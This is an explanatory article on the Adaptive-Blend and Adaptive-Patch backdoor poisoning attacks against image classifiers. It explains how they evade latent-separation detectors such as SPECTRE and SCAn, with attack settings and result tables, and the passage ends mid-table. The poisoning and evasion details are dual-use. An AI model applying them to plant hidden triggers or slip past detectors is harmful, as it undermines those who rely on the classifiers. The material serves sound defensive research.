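# The Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch backdoor attacks and detection by latent separation

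## Backdoor poisoning and the detectors that look for separate clusters

Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch are two backdoor attacks on image classifiers, the neural networks that sort pictures into categories. A network with a backdoor behaves normally on ordinary pictures but gives an answer the attacker chose whenever a picture contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) designed the two attacks to test whether poisoned training images form their own cluster inside the trained network, as several well-known detectors assume. Those detectors had caught earlier, simpler attacks. The paper appeared in 2023 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

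### Poisoning the training data

Both attacks are poison-only, meaning that the attacker changes a small part of the training data and the victim then trains a network from scratch on the poisoned data. Other backdoor attacks also let the attacker control the training procedure or the finished network's weights. Poison-only attacks are a realistic threat to anyone who gathers training data from many sources and cannot check them all. An attack succeeds if the network assigns images containing the trigger to the attacker's chosen target class while staying about as accurate as a clean network on all other images. A loss of accuracy on those other images would show up in routine testing.

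BadNet, the simplest example, uses a small patch as its trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) copied images of handwritten digits, brightened a single pixel or a small pattern in the bottom right corner, gave the copies a wrong label and added them to the training set. In the single-pixel tests that targeted one digit with one wrong label, the network's error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and it failed to give triggered digits the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time. On photographs of US road signs, a trigger the size of a Post-it note made the network classify more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues assumed that the attacker was a contractor who also trained the network, and in some runs they adjusted the training settings. The attack relied mostly on the poisoned data, though, and later researchers run BadNet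 as a poison-only attack.

Blend replaces the patch with a faint image laid over the whole picture. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) compute the poisoned picture as α·k + (1 − α)·x, where x is the original picture and k is the pattern. With α = 0.2, each pixel is four-fifths original and one-fifth pattern. One of their patterns was a Hello Kitty cartoon. Their attacker knows neither the network nor the rest of the training data, yet 115 poisoned pictures among roughly 600,000 could be enough for a success rate above 80% on face recognition.

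### Why poisoned images end up in their own cluster

A classifier consists of a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers called the latent representation, and a last linear layer, which turns that list into a predicted class. In ResNet-20, which Qi and colleagues use in their main experiments, the list has 64 numbers.

Suppose the target class is "deer" and the attacker has put the trigger on some images of trucks and labeled them as deer. In the trained model's latent representations of all training images labeled "deer", the real deer and the triggered trucks tend to form two clusters. This tendency is called latent separation. Qi and colleagues plotted the representations for six earlier attacks, including BadNet and Blend, and saw two clusters each time. Detectors that look for these clusters rely on the latent separability assumption, which is that poisoning always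 produces them. Qi and colleagues later broke this assumption with their own attacks.

There are two possible explanations for the clusters. The first is that the trigger must produce a strong signal. A triggered truck still looks like a truck, so the network can classify it as "deer" only if the trigger's signal overpowers all the truck features. Only poisoned images contain that signal, and it separates them from the real deer. The second is that the network learns a shortcut, a separate rule under which the trigger alone means "deer". This rule needs none of the features used for the ordinary task, so the network has in effect learned two unrelated tasks, and nothing in training pushes it to represent their examples alike.

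Qi and colleagues call these perspectives heuristic and complementary. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) provide some experimental support in *Demon in the Variant*. They poisoned GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs with 43 classes, by adding a trigger to 200 images from a single class (0.5% of the training set) and changing their labels to the target class. The network then assigned 54.6% of triggered images from all classes to the target class, although it had seen the trigger on only one kind of sign. When they pasted the trigger onto random images that belonged to no class, the figure was 98.7%. The trigger evidently works on its own, and best when little else in the picture competes with it, which is consistent with both explanations.

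### Detectors that look for an unusual direction

Qi and colleagues tested their attacks on four detectors that share a basic routine. The defender trains an ordinary network on the suspect data, collects its representations of the examples in each class, deletes suspicious examples and trains again. The four detectors differ in how they find the suspicious examples. Some later detectors change the training itself.

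Spectral Signatures looks for the direction in which a class varies most. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proceed as follows for each class:

1. Compute the average representation and subtract it from every example. (Their main tests read the representation from a slightly earlier layer, the second-to-last residual unit.)
2. Find the top singular vector v of the centered data, which is the direction of greatest variance.
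3. Score each example by the square of its projection on v.
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisoned ones.

The defender must supply an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples but needs no clean data. The defender also doesn't need to know the target class, because the method is applied to every class in the same way. In the reported ResNet runs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes, the method left at most 7 of 500 poisoned images. With 250 poisoned images, it left as many as 57, but retraining removed the backdoor even in that case. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models of program code.

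Detection depends on v pointing from the clean group toward the poisoned one. The proofs of Tran and colleagues show that this requires the gap between the groups to add enough variance along the line between their averages. If a share ε of a class is poisoned and the averages lie a distance d apart, the gap adds ε(1 − ε)·d² to that variance.

An example with invented distances has 5,000 clean and 150 poisoned points, each group with variance 1 along that line. Here ε is about 0.029, so the gap adds about 0.028·d² to the variance, for a total of 3.8 at d = 10 and 1.11 at d = 2. The clean images might also vary in some harmless way, such as pose, with variance 2 along another direction. The method would then still find the poisoned direction at d = 10, because it has the greatest variance, but would find pose at d = 2. If the poisoned images are no more unusual in pose than the clean ones,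 removing the 225 images with the highest scores at d = 2 catches only six or seven of the 150 poisoned ones, about as many as removing images at random.

The general guarantee requires a larger distance. Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the groups almost completely if d² is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² bounds the variance of both groups in every direction. With σ² = 1 and the numbers above, d would have to exceed 14. The method can still work at smaller distances, but the guarantee covers a small share of poison only when the poisoned images are far from the clean ones.

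*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this failure on CIFAR-10. An attack using 125 poisoned images with a one-pixel trigger succeeded 63% of the time. After cleaning with Spectral Signatures, it succeeded 83% of the time, because the method had removed clean images. Splitting the poisoned images between two one-pixel triggers, and showing both triggers at test time, defeated Spectral Signatures even with 500 poisoned images.

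SPECTRE, their own detector, rescales the data before it looks for outliers. The steps are:

1. Project the representations of a class onto their top k directions. The layer they used has 4,096 dimensions, far too many for a reliable covariance estimate from 5,000 images.
2. Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean majority with a robust estimator, a statistical method that tolerates a limited share of corrupted points.
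3. Whiten the data, which means rescaling it so that the clean points have variance of about 1 in every direction.
4. Give each whitened point h a "quantum entropy" score, hᵀQh / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ − I)/(‖Σ‖ − 1)). Here Σ is the covariance of the whitened data, I the identity matrix and ‖Σ‖ the largest variance in any direction.
5. Remove the highest-scoring examples, again 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned ones.

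In the illustration, whitening shrinks the pose direction from 2 to about 1, and the poisoned direction, at 1.11, becomes the largest. The margin is small enough that sampling noise could still hide the poisoned direction. The parameter α in the score covers cases where the poison does not lie along a single direction. At α = 0 the score depends only on a point's distance from the center, and as α grows it concentrates on the top direction. Hayase and colleagues set α to 4 throughout.

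Whitening with the robust covariance estimate let the procedure remove 124 of 125 poisoned images in a test where the trigger was a faint wave pattern. The procedure removed 67 with the ordinary covariance and none without whitening. The defender again has to estimate the amount of poison but needs no clean data. SPECTRE chooses k and the target class by running the procedure on each candidate pair and keeping the one with the highest average score. It identified the right class in every test where the attack had succeeded more than 33% of the time.

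### Detectors that split a class in two

Activation Clustering looks for the two groups directly. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, take the latent representations of a class, reduce them to a few dimensions with independent component analysis, and run k-means with k = 2, which divides the points between two centers. K-means always returns two clusters, poison or no poison, so the defender still has to judge whether one of them is suspicious. The paper gives three ways to do this:

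- Compare sizes. Clean classes tended to split roughly in half, while a poisoned class gave one small cluster. Qi and colleagues used this rule in their tests and removed any cluster with less than 35% of its class.
- Measure how well two clusters fit the data, using the silhouette score (defined below). If the fit is good, the smaller cluster is the suspect.
- Retrain without the cluster and classify its members. If the new network mostly assigns them to some other class, their labels were probably false.

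The method requires no trusted data, but the first two rules work only if poison is a minority of the class. If the share of poison is small, k-means may also fail to separate it, because splitting the clean majority in half can lower the k-means objective more than isolating a few outliers.

Tang and colleagues defeated Activation Clustering with an attack called TaCT, whose trigger works only on images from one chosen class. They add cover images, which carry the trigger but come from other classes and keep their true labels. The network then has to use the picture's content as well as the trigger, which brings its representations of poisoned and clean images closer together. At a setting that caught 95% of poisoned classes on traffic signs, Activation Clustering wrongly flagged 77.5% of clean ones.

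Their answer was SCAn, which uses information from all the other classes. It treats a representation as the sum of an identity, shared by the whole class, and a variation, such as lighting or pose, that follows the same distribution in every class. A poisoned class therefore has two identities instead of one. SCAn estimates the covariance of the variation from a set of clean images. It then fits each class with one center and with two, finding the two by repeatedly reassigning points and recomputing the averages. A likelihood-ratio test measures how much better two centers describe the data. Some improvement is normal even in a clean class, so SCAn flags only classes whose result lies far from the median across classes. Tang and colleagues set the threshold at e², about 7.4. Qi and colleagues used e, about 2.7, which flags classes more readily. In a flagged class, the defender discards the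 subgroup that appears to be poisoned.

At the same 95% setting, SCAn wrongly flagged 0.15% of clean classes under TaCT. SCAn requires the defender to have some clean images. Tang and colleagues used 10% of the data in their main tests and found that 0.3% could be enough. The comparison between classes also requires most classes to be clean. With 1% clean data, SCAn began to miss some poisoned classes once an attacker planted eight or more triggers, each aimed at a different class.

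### How researchers measure the results

The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the network assigns to the target class. Clean accuracy is the network's accuracy on ordinary test images. Qi and colleagues report both before any defense and again after they clean the data with a detector and retrain the network.

Two more measures describe how well a detector cleans the data. A payload sample is a training example with both the trigger and the target label. The elimination rate is the share of payload samples that the detector removes, and the sacrifice rate is the share of clean examples it removes. The sacrifice rate depends partly on the detector's design. With 150 payload samples in CIFAR-10, Spectral Signatures removes 225 images from each of ten classes, so even if it catches every payload sample, it also removes 2,100 clean images, about 4.2% of the data.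 SPECTRE removes 225 images from only one class, so it would remove only 75 clean images if it caught every payload sample.

The silhouette score measures latent separation. For each example, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own group and b its average distance to the members of the other group. The score is (b − a)/max(a, b), averaged over all examples. It runs from −1 to 1, although Qi and colleagues give the range as 0 to 1. An example with a = 4 and b = 3, closer to the other group than to its own, scores −0.25. Values near 1 mean two tight, distant clusters, and values near 0 mean heavy overlap. Qi and colleagues compute the score from the true division into clean and poisoned images, a division no defender has. Activation Clustering computes it on the two clusters k-means returns, so its score can be high for a split unrelated to poisoning.

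## How Adaptive-Blend works and what its tests showed

Adaptive-Blend changes the plain Blend attack in two ways. It keeps the correct labels on some of the training images that carry the trigger, and it uses a fainter, less complete trigger in training than in the later attack. Adaptive-Patch applies the same ideas to a patch trigger, and Qi and colleagues present both attacks as cases of one framework.

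### The shared framework

The attacker picks training images at random from all classes and adds the trigger to each. Each image then gets the target class as its label with probability 1 − η, or keeps its true label with probability η. The images with the target label are the payload samples, which create the backdoor. Qi and colleagues call the correctly labeled ones regularization samples and call η the conservatism ratio. In BadNet and plain Blend, η is zero. With η = 0.5 and "deer" as the target class, about half of the truck images with the trigger are labeled "deer" and the rest "truck".

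Regularization samples work against both suspected causes of latent separation. If the trigger signal were strong enough to overpower all the truck features, the network would classify the correctly labeled trucks as deer too, and training penalizes each such error. The shortcut rule that the trigger alone means "deer" fails on the same images. No other simple rule can replace it because the labels are random, so the network has to combine the trigger with incidental details of individual pictures to fit all the labels. Qi and colleagues expected the representation of a payload sample to become a more even mix of trigger features and ordinary ones.

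Tang and colleagues' earlier TaCT attack also used correctly labeled images with a trigger as cover. Mo, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *TED-LaST*, call this trick "laundry" and trace it to TaCT. In TaCT, a triggered image's class determines its label, and a network can learn that rule. When Qi and colleagues ran TaCT with 150 payload samples and 150 cover images, SPECTRE removed every payload sample. When they gave TaCT the varied patch triggers of Adaptive-Patch, SPECTRE still removed 99.3% of the payload samples, but it removed none for Adaptive-Patch itself. The random labels therefore seem to matter, not just the presence of correctly labeled triggered images.

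Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, attribute the two attacks' effectiveness to a coupling between the backdoor task and the ordinary one. This is the reverse of the shortcut explanation, because a network that uses the same features for both tasks will not separate their examples as sharply.

Regularization samples also train the network to ignore the trigger, which works against the attacker. Qi and colleagues offset this by using a weak trigger on all the poisoned training images and the full trigger at test time, so a test image contains more of the trigger than any regularization sample did. Chen and colleagues had introduced the weaker training trigger earlier, to keep people inspecting the data from noticing it.

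The framework also varies the trigger from one training image to the next. Qi and colleagues expected this to stop the payload samples' representations from gathering in one compact cluster. Mo and colleagues add that varied, partial triggers keep the network from forming a sudden and easily detected association between the trigger and the target class.

### Adaptive-Blend's trigger, and why it still works

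Qi and colleagues started from Blend because it had produced the least latent separation of the six earlier attacks they examined. Adaptive-Blend uses the same Hello Kitty picture as its trigger, with these settings:

- The conservatism ratio η is 0.5, which gives equal numbers of payload and regularization samples.
- A 4 × 4 grid divides the trigger into 16 pieces, and each poisoned training image gets a random half of them.
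- The opacity is 0.15 in training.
- At test time the attacker applies the whole trigger at an opacity of 0.20, as in plain Blend.

In a poisoned training image, the blending changes only the pixels in the chosen pieces, which make up half the image. The trigger's average weight over the image is therefore 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075. At test time it is 0.20, about 2.7 times as much.

This difference helps explain why the backdoor works even though half of the triggered training images keep their true labels. Suppose, as a simplification, that evidence for the target class is proportional to the trigger's weight, and evidence for the true class is proportional to the original picture's weight. In training, these weights average 0.075 and 0.925. The two kinds of evidence should roughly balance at these weights, because the triggered images are split evenly between the target label and the true one.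 At test time the weights are 0.20 and 0.80, so the evidence for the target class is 2.7 times as strong and the evidence for the true class is about 14% weaker. The ratio between them therefore shifts about threefold toward the target class.

One experiment fits this account well, although real networks are not linear and can memorize individual training images. When Qi and colleagues kept the regularization samples but used the full trigger in both training and testing, the attack succeeded on 52.1% of triggered test images, close to the half expected from the training labels. With the weaker training trigger, the success rate was 76.5%.

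Choosing the pieces at random adds only limited variety to the poisoned images. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight pieces out of 16, so few poisoned images carry exactly the same set. But any two images share four pieces on average, and all the pieces come from one picture.

### The main experiment

The main test used a ResNet-20 network trained on CIFAR-10, with 150 payload and 150 regularization samples among 50,000 training images. Qi and colleagues trained three networks with different random seeds for each configuration and averaged the results. Because data augmentation (here, random flips and crops of the training images) can change how well a detector works, they trained networks with and without it and reported whichever result was better for the detector.

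Adaptive-Blend succeeded on 76.5% of triggered test images, compared with 89.0% for plain Blend with the same number of payload samples. Clean accuracy was 91.6% with Adaptive-Blend, 91.7% with plain Blend and 92.0% for a network trained without poison. The silhouette score fell from 0.261 with plain Blend to 0.107 with Adaptive-Blend. Very roughly, this means an image was 35% farther from the other group than from its own under plain Blend, and 12% farther under Adaptive-Blend.

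The results after each detector had cleaned the data were as follows:

| Detector | Payload removed, plain Blend | Payload removed, Adaptive-Blend | Success after retraining, plain Blend | Success after retraining, Adaptive-Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 53.8% | 13.3% | 58.6% | 62.0% |
| Activation Clustering | 0.0% | 0.0% | 87.8% | 76.0% |
| SCAn | 0.0% | 0.0% | 87.8% | 78.2% |
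| SPECTRE | 96.4% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 69.0% |

The strongest evidence for the adaptive design comes from tests against the SPECTRE defense. SPECTRE removed almost all the payload samples in the plain Blend attack, and the backdoor nearly disappeared. But it removed only about ten of the 150 payload samples in Adaptive-Blend, hardly more than the six or seven that random removal would catch.

The zeros for Activation Clustering and SCAn are much weaker evidence that the adaptive design helps, because both detectors also removed none of plain Blend's payload samples. Spectral Signatures removed a smaller share of Adaptive-Blend's payload than of plain Blend's, though still about three times what random removal would catch. But the success rates after retraining were similar, because plain Blend also survived that detector. With 150 payload samples, the adaptive design would have helped an attacker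 little against any detector except SPECTRE.

Qi and colleagues also ran plain Blend with 300 payload samples, to match the total number of images that Adaptive-Blend alters. The attack success rate before any defense rose to 95.3%. Activation Clustering removed 85.3% of the payload samples, SCAn removed 94.7%, and SPECTRE removed 98.7%.

The fairer comparison depends on how one counts the attacker's budget. Qi and colleagues prefer to count only payload samples, arguing that regularization samples cannot create a backdoor by themselves. By that count, Activation Clustering and SCAn did equally badly against Adaptive-Blend and plain Blend. If the budget is the total number of altered images, Adaptive-Blend evaded both detectors but plain Blend did not. But the regularization samples may not explain this difference, since an attacker could also have evaded both detectors by using plain Blend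 with 150 payload samples and leaving the other 150 images unaltered.

### What each component contributes

SPECTRE is therefore the most useful detector for comparing versions of the attack. Each version in this table has 150 payload samples:

| Training trigger | Regularization samples | Success before defense | Payload removed by SPECTRE | Success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | No | 89.0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
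| Full | Yes | 52.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Weak and partial | No | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| Weak and partial | Yes | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |

Regularization samples account for most of Adaptive-Blend's ability to evade detection. Adding them to plain Blend cut the share of poisoned samples that SPECTRE removed from 96.4% to 28.0%, but it also reduced the attack's success rate by more than a third. Using weak, partial triggers alone did not lower the success rate, but it was much less effective at hiding the poisoned samples. These triggers mainly help by restoring much of the success lost to the regularization samples. The attack needs both components to evade SPECTRE and keep most of its success.

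Qi and colleagues credit the random pieces with improving success and stealth. However, this experiment removes the trigger's variety and its weakness together, so it cannot show how much variety contributes by itself. The expected scattering of representations is a plausible explanation, but it was not tested separately.

Regularization samples also helped hide M-Way, an earlier attack that uses several separate pixels as triggers and whose triggers already differ between training and testing. SPECTRE removed 64.0% of the original attack's payload samples, and SCAn removed 55.3%. After Qi and colleagues added regularization samples, SPECTRE removed 10.0% and SCAn removed none, while the attack's success rate before any defense fell from 87.7% to 73.8%.

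Qi and colleagues then varied the number of regularization samples in Adaptive-Blend from 0 to 450, keeping 150 payload samples throughout. A selection of the results against SPECTRE:

| Regularization samples | Success before defense | Payload removed by SPECTRE | Success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 86.5% | 45.3% | 29.2% |
| 100 | 83.9% | 37.1% | 37.9% |
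| 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| 200 | 74.1% | 0.0% | 78.2% |
| 300 | 65.6% | 0.0% | 57.9% |
| 450 | 56.5% | 0.0% | 62.8% |

Before any defense is applied, the attack's success rate falls steadily as correctly labeled triggered images increasingly outnumber the payload images. It stays above 50% even with 450 correctly labeled images, when only a quarter of the triggered training images have the target label, presumably because the trigger is much stronger at test time than in training.

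With 200 or more regularization samples, SPECTRE removed no payload samples. Removing images at random from the target class would almost certainly have caught a few, so the most likely explanation is that SPECTRE, which cleans only one class, picked the wrong one. If so, SPECTRE failed at identifying the target class, before its ranking of individual images mattered.

In the same rows, attack success after retraining differed from its earlier value by up to eight points in either direction, although each figure is an average of three runs. No payload had been removed, so success should have stayed about the same, and the differences are a sign of noise. Small differences between attacks or detectors in these tables therefore mean little.

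### Too few payload samples, or too many

Adaptive-Blend creates only a weak backdoor when it has too few payload samples. With 50 payload samples and 50 regularization samples, it succeeded on 18.1% of triggered test images. With 100 of each, it succeeded on 58.2%. SPECTRE removed 2.0% of the payload samples in the first case and none in the second.

Plain Blend works better at such low doses, but it does not become hard to detect. With 50 payload samples, it succeeded 69.7% of the time. SPECTRE removed 84.0% of those samples, which cut the success rate to 8.7%. A small dose alone therefore cannot explain Adaptive-Blend's stealth against SPECTRE.

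Qi and colleagues also increased the payload to 1,000 samples, with regularization samples in proportion. The elimination rate stayed below 30% with up to 200 payload samples, but at 1,000 the attack lost much of its stealth. In their explanation, a pattern repeated on so many images becomes statistically significant, and the network learns a strong signal for it despite the regularization.

Detection could also become easier with more payload samples even if the network represented each one exactly as before. The gap d between poisoned and clean images adds ε(1 − ε)·d² to the variance, and this amount grows with the poisoned share ε. Going from 150 payload samples to 1,000 raises ε(1 − ε) from about 0.028 to 0.139, so the same gap would add about five times as much variance.

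The attack works only when the number of payload samples is neither too small nor too large. In the CIFAR-10 tests, it mostly failed with 50 payload samples and was much easier to detect with 1,000.

### The difference that remains

Qi and colleagues plotted the latent representations with t-SNE, a method that reduces many dimensions to two while trying to keep neighbors together. With Adaptive-Blend, the poisoned and clean images of the target class appear mixed in the plot. A two-dimensional plot can hide a difference that exists in the full space, so they also ran a more demanding check.

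Qi and colleagues also fitted a support vector machine, which finds the flat boundary that best separates two labeled groups, to the representations of the target class. Like the silhouette score, this check relies on knowing which images are poisoned and which are clean. They then plotted each image's distance from the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Adaptive-Blend's poisoned and clean images lay much closer together than those of the non-adaptive attacks, but their distances were still distributed differently.

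Part of that difference may come from the fitting itself. With only 150 payload samples in 64 dimensions, a fitted plane would show some difference even between groups with identical distributions. Qi and colleagues still treat the remaining difference as real, and they do not say that their attacks make poisoned images indistinguishable from clean ones. If they are right, the representation still contains the information a detector needs, and the four detectors failed because they could not find it without the labels.

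Attacks that also control training have already made the features of poisoned and clean images indistinguishable. Qi and colleagues leave open whether a poison-only attack could do the same. The labels don't rule it out, because the last layer has to assign both groups to the same class anyway. Zhu and colleagues later built versions of both attacks whose poisoned and clean images are highly entangled in t-SNE plots. But they did this by reducing the distance between the two groups' features during training, which a poison-only attacker cannot do directly. Such an attacker can still choose which images to poison. He, Xing and colleagues (2023) found in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* that, with BadNet and Blend, images near the center of their true class tend to be farther from the target class after poisoning.

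## Adaptive-Patch, and both attacks on other data, networks and defenses

Adaptive-Patch applies the same framework to small patches like BadNet's, which are harder to hide because they usually cause more latent separation. On CIFAR-10, Qi and colleagues measured a silhouette score of 0.474 for BadNet and 0.261 for plain Blend. A likely reason is that an opaque patch adds the same sharp pattern to every poisoned image, and a network can recognize it without using the rest of the picture. Qi and colleagues therefore raised the conservatism ratio η from 1/2 to 2/3, so that two of every three training images with a trigger keep their true labels.

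Adaptive-Patch uses four patches. Each poisoned training image gets one, chosen at random and partly transparent. At test time the attacker adds two of the four to the same image, both fully opaque. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) ran the official code for both attacks and measured how much the triggers change the pixels of CIFAR-10 images. The total change was 3.3 times as large at test time as in training for Adaptive-Patch, and 2.7 times for Adaptive-Blend.

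In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, with 150 payload and 300 regularization samples, Adaptive-Patch succeeded on 97.5% of triggered test images. BadNet succeeded on 99.9%, and clean accuracy was 91.5% with either attack. Adaptive-Patch lowered the silhouette score to 0.086, slightly below Adaptive-Blend's. It also needs fewer poisoned samples than Adaptive-Blend. With 50 payload samples, Adaptive-Patch succeeded 75.1% of the time, compared with 18.1% for Adaptive-Blend.

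### Testing the role of the correctly labeled images

BadNet is not an ideal baseline, because it uses a different patch. Qi and colleagues therefore also ran an attack they call K-trigger, which has the same patches as Adaptive-Patch in training and at test time but no regularization samples. It succeeded on every triggered test image. The first three columns of figures show the share of payload samples that each detector removed:

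| Detector | BadNet | K-trigger | Adaptive-Patch | Adaptive-Patch's success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 98.0% | 62.7% | 10.0% | 93.1% |
| Activation Clustering | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 97.5% |
| SCAn | 99.1% | 92.0% | 0.0% | 97.5% |
| SPECTRE | 100.0% | 94.7% | 0.0% | 94.8% |

Adaptive-Patch needed its regularization samples to evade SCAn and SPECTRE, which removed nearly all of K-trigger's payload samples but none of Adaptive-Patch's. The regularization samples also helped against Spectral Signatures, which removed only 15 of Adaptive-Patch's 150 payload samples, about twice as many as random removal would. They were not needed against Activation Clustering, which the varied, faint patches evaded on their own.

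SPECTRE's rate of exactly zero again suggests that it cleaned the wrong class. The comparison with K-trigger therefore tests SPECTRE's whole procedure, including its choice of class, and a defender who already knew the target class might do better.

The random choice of labels also seems to matter, since SPECTRE still detected a version of TaCT that used the four patches. Qi and colleagues gave that version two correctly labeled images for every payload sample, the same ratio as in Adaptive-Patch. Even with only 50 payload samples, SPECTRE removed 90.0% of them, compared with 6.0% for Adaptive-Patch.

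However, besides using a different labeling rule, TaCT takes all its payload samples from one source class, whereas Adaptive-Patch takes them from every class. TaCT's payload samples may cluster partly because images of the same kind of object resemble one another.

M-Way, as Hayase and colleagues describe it, gives each group of poisoned training images its own pixel and shows all the pixels together at test time. Its triggers are therefore already varied, and weaker in training than at test time, which makes it a cleaner test of the effect of regularization samples. Adding these samples hid most of its payload from SPECTRE, and after retraining the attack succeeded 62.5% of the time, compared with 2.4% for the original version.

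The M-Way results also show that a detector can stop an attack without finding most of the payload. Spectral Signatures removed only a third of the original version's payload samples, but the attack's success rate after retraining fell from 87.7% to 4.7%. For the tests on other data and networks, Qi and colleagues report elimination rates but not success after retraining, so those results alone don't show whether the attacks would survive.

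### Other images and other networks

Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks on GTSRB, the traffic-sign set, and on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs from ten classes of the ImageNet collection. They used ResNet-20 for both. They also attacked two other networks on CIFAR-10, VGG-16 and MobileNet-V2, whose latent representations have 512 and 1,280 numbers instead of 64. The last four columns show the share of payload samples removed:

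| Setting | Attack | Success before defense | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | Blend | 86.4% | 70.9% | 84.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GTSRB | Adaptive-Blend | 82.2% | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GTSRB | BadNet | 99.5% | 100.0% | 97.7% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| GTSRB | Adaptive-Patch | 63.1% | 74.4% | 0.0% | 35.6% | 0.0% |
| Imagenette | Blend | 93.1% | 21.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
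| Imagenette | Adaptive-Blend | 60.8% | 7.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Imagenette | Single patch | 98.3% | 70.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Imagenette | Adaptive-Patch | 85.7% | 14.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| VGG-16 | Adaptive-Blend | 74.0% | 59.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| VGG-16 | Adaptive-Patch | 63.6% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MobileNet-V2 | Adaptive-Blend | 72.2% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
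| MobileNet-V2 | Adaptive-Patch | 96.4% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On GTSRB, SPECTRE removed none of the payload from either Adaptive-Blend or plain Blend, so the adaptive design does not explain its failure. Activation Clustering removed 84.8% of plain Blend's payload but none of Adaptive-Blend's, which is better evidence for the design.

Adaptive-Patch did worse on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10. Its success rate was 63.1%, even though Qi and colleagues had increased the share of poisoned images to compensate for the larger number of classes. Spectral Signatures removed 74.4% of its payload. It also removed 25.4% of the clean images, because it removes the same number of suspects from each of the 43 classes. Removing that many images at random from a class of average size would catch about a quarter of the payload, so Spectral Signatures had probably detected a real difference between the payload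 and clean images.

Qi and colleagues conclude that their attacks were consistently harder to detect on GTSRB than the non-adaptive ones, but TaCT is an exception. Activation Clustering, SCAn and SPECTRE all missed its entire payload, whereas SCAn caught 35.6% of Adaptive-Patch's. Only Spectral Signatures detected TaCT, removing 97.5% of its payload.

The Imagenette results support the adaptive design more clearly. SPECTRE removed all the payload samples from both simple attacks and none from either adaptive attack. Spectral Signatures did no better than chance against Adaptive-Patch, removing 14.9% of the payload samples and 15.0% of the clean images. Activation Clustering and SCAn removed none of the adaptive attacks' payload samples, but they missed the simple attacks too, so their results don't show whether the adaptive design helped.

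These attacks differed slightly from those on CIFAR-10. Qi and colleagues found the Hello Kitty picture too weak for the larger photographs and replaced it with random noise. For Adaptive-Patch, they made the previously faint training patches fully opaque and roughly tripled the share of poisoned images. The test trigger was therefore stronger than the training triggers mainly because it combined two patches.

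Tajalli and colleagues found that Adaptive-Patch does not transfer easily to other data. With a ResNet-18 and 0.3% of the training images poisoned, the attack succeeded 92.2% of the time on CIFAR-10 but less than 3% of the time on Imagenette and on two datasets with more classes, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. On Imagenette, 0.3% is fewer than 30 images, but BadNet still succeeded 86.7% of the time at that rate. Adaptive-Blend transferred better, with success rates from 54.4% to 87.9% across the four datasets. They trained only one network per setting, so small differences could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop from 92.2% to under 3% on three datasets.

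Raising the poisoning rate doesn't always make Adaptive-Patch more successful. When Tajalli and colleagues raised it to 5% on CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate fell to 30.1%. Success was similarly low on a VGG-16 (28.7%) and on ViT-Small, a transformer (23.4%). This may be because the training set then contains enough correctly labeled images with the patches for the network to learn that the patches usually don't change the label. On CIFAR-100, however, the same increase raised the success rate to 66.7%.

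The choice of network also affects detection. With MobileNet-V2, Spectral Signatures caught less of either attack's payload than random removal would. With VGG-16, it caught more than half of each while removing only about 4% of the clean images. About 61 of Adaptive-Blend's 150 payload samples would then remain, which may be too few for a strong backdoor, since the attack mostly failed on ResNet-20 with 50 payload samples. Adaptive-Patch would keep about 70, and it worked fairly well on ResNet-20 with 50.

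The other three detectors removed nothing on either network. Qi and colleagues did not run the plain attacks on these networks, so it is unclear how much of this failure is due to the adaptive design and how much to the detectors working poorly with longer representations. SCAn, for example, had not finished on MobileNet-V2 after two hours, so they reduced the representations to 128 dimensions.

### Defenses that do not look for clusters

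Qi and colleagues also tested both attacks on CIFAR-10 against five defenses that do not rely on latent separation:

- Fine-Pruning removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images, on the theory that the backdoor uses them.
- Neural Attention Distillation fine-tunes a copy of the network on clean images, then trains the original to imitate the copy.
- Anti-Backdoor Learning isolates the 1% of training images with the lowest loss, which are supposed to be mostly poisoned, and uses them to unlearn the backdoor.
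- Neural Cleanse searches, for each class, for the smallest pattern that would make the network assign all other images to that class. If one class needs an unusually small pattern, the defender trains the network to ignore that pattern.
- STRIP overlays other pictures on an image and checks whether the network's prediction changes. A prediction that hardly changes suggests a trigger.

| Defense | What the figures show | Blend | Adaptive-Blend | BadNet | Adaptive-Patch |
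|---|---|---|---|---|---|
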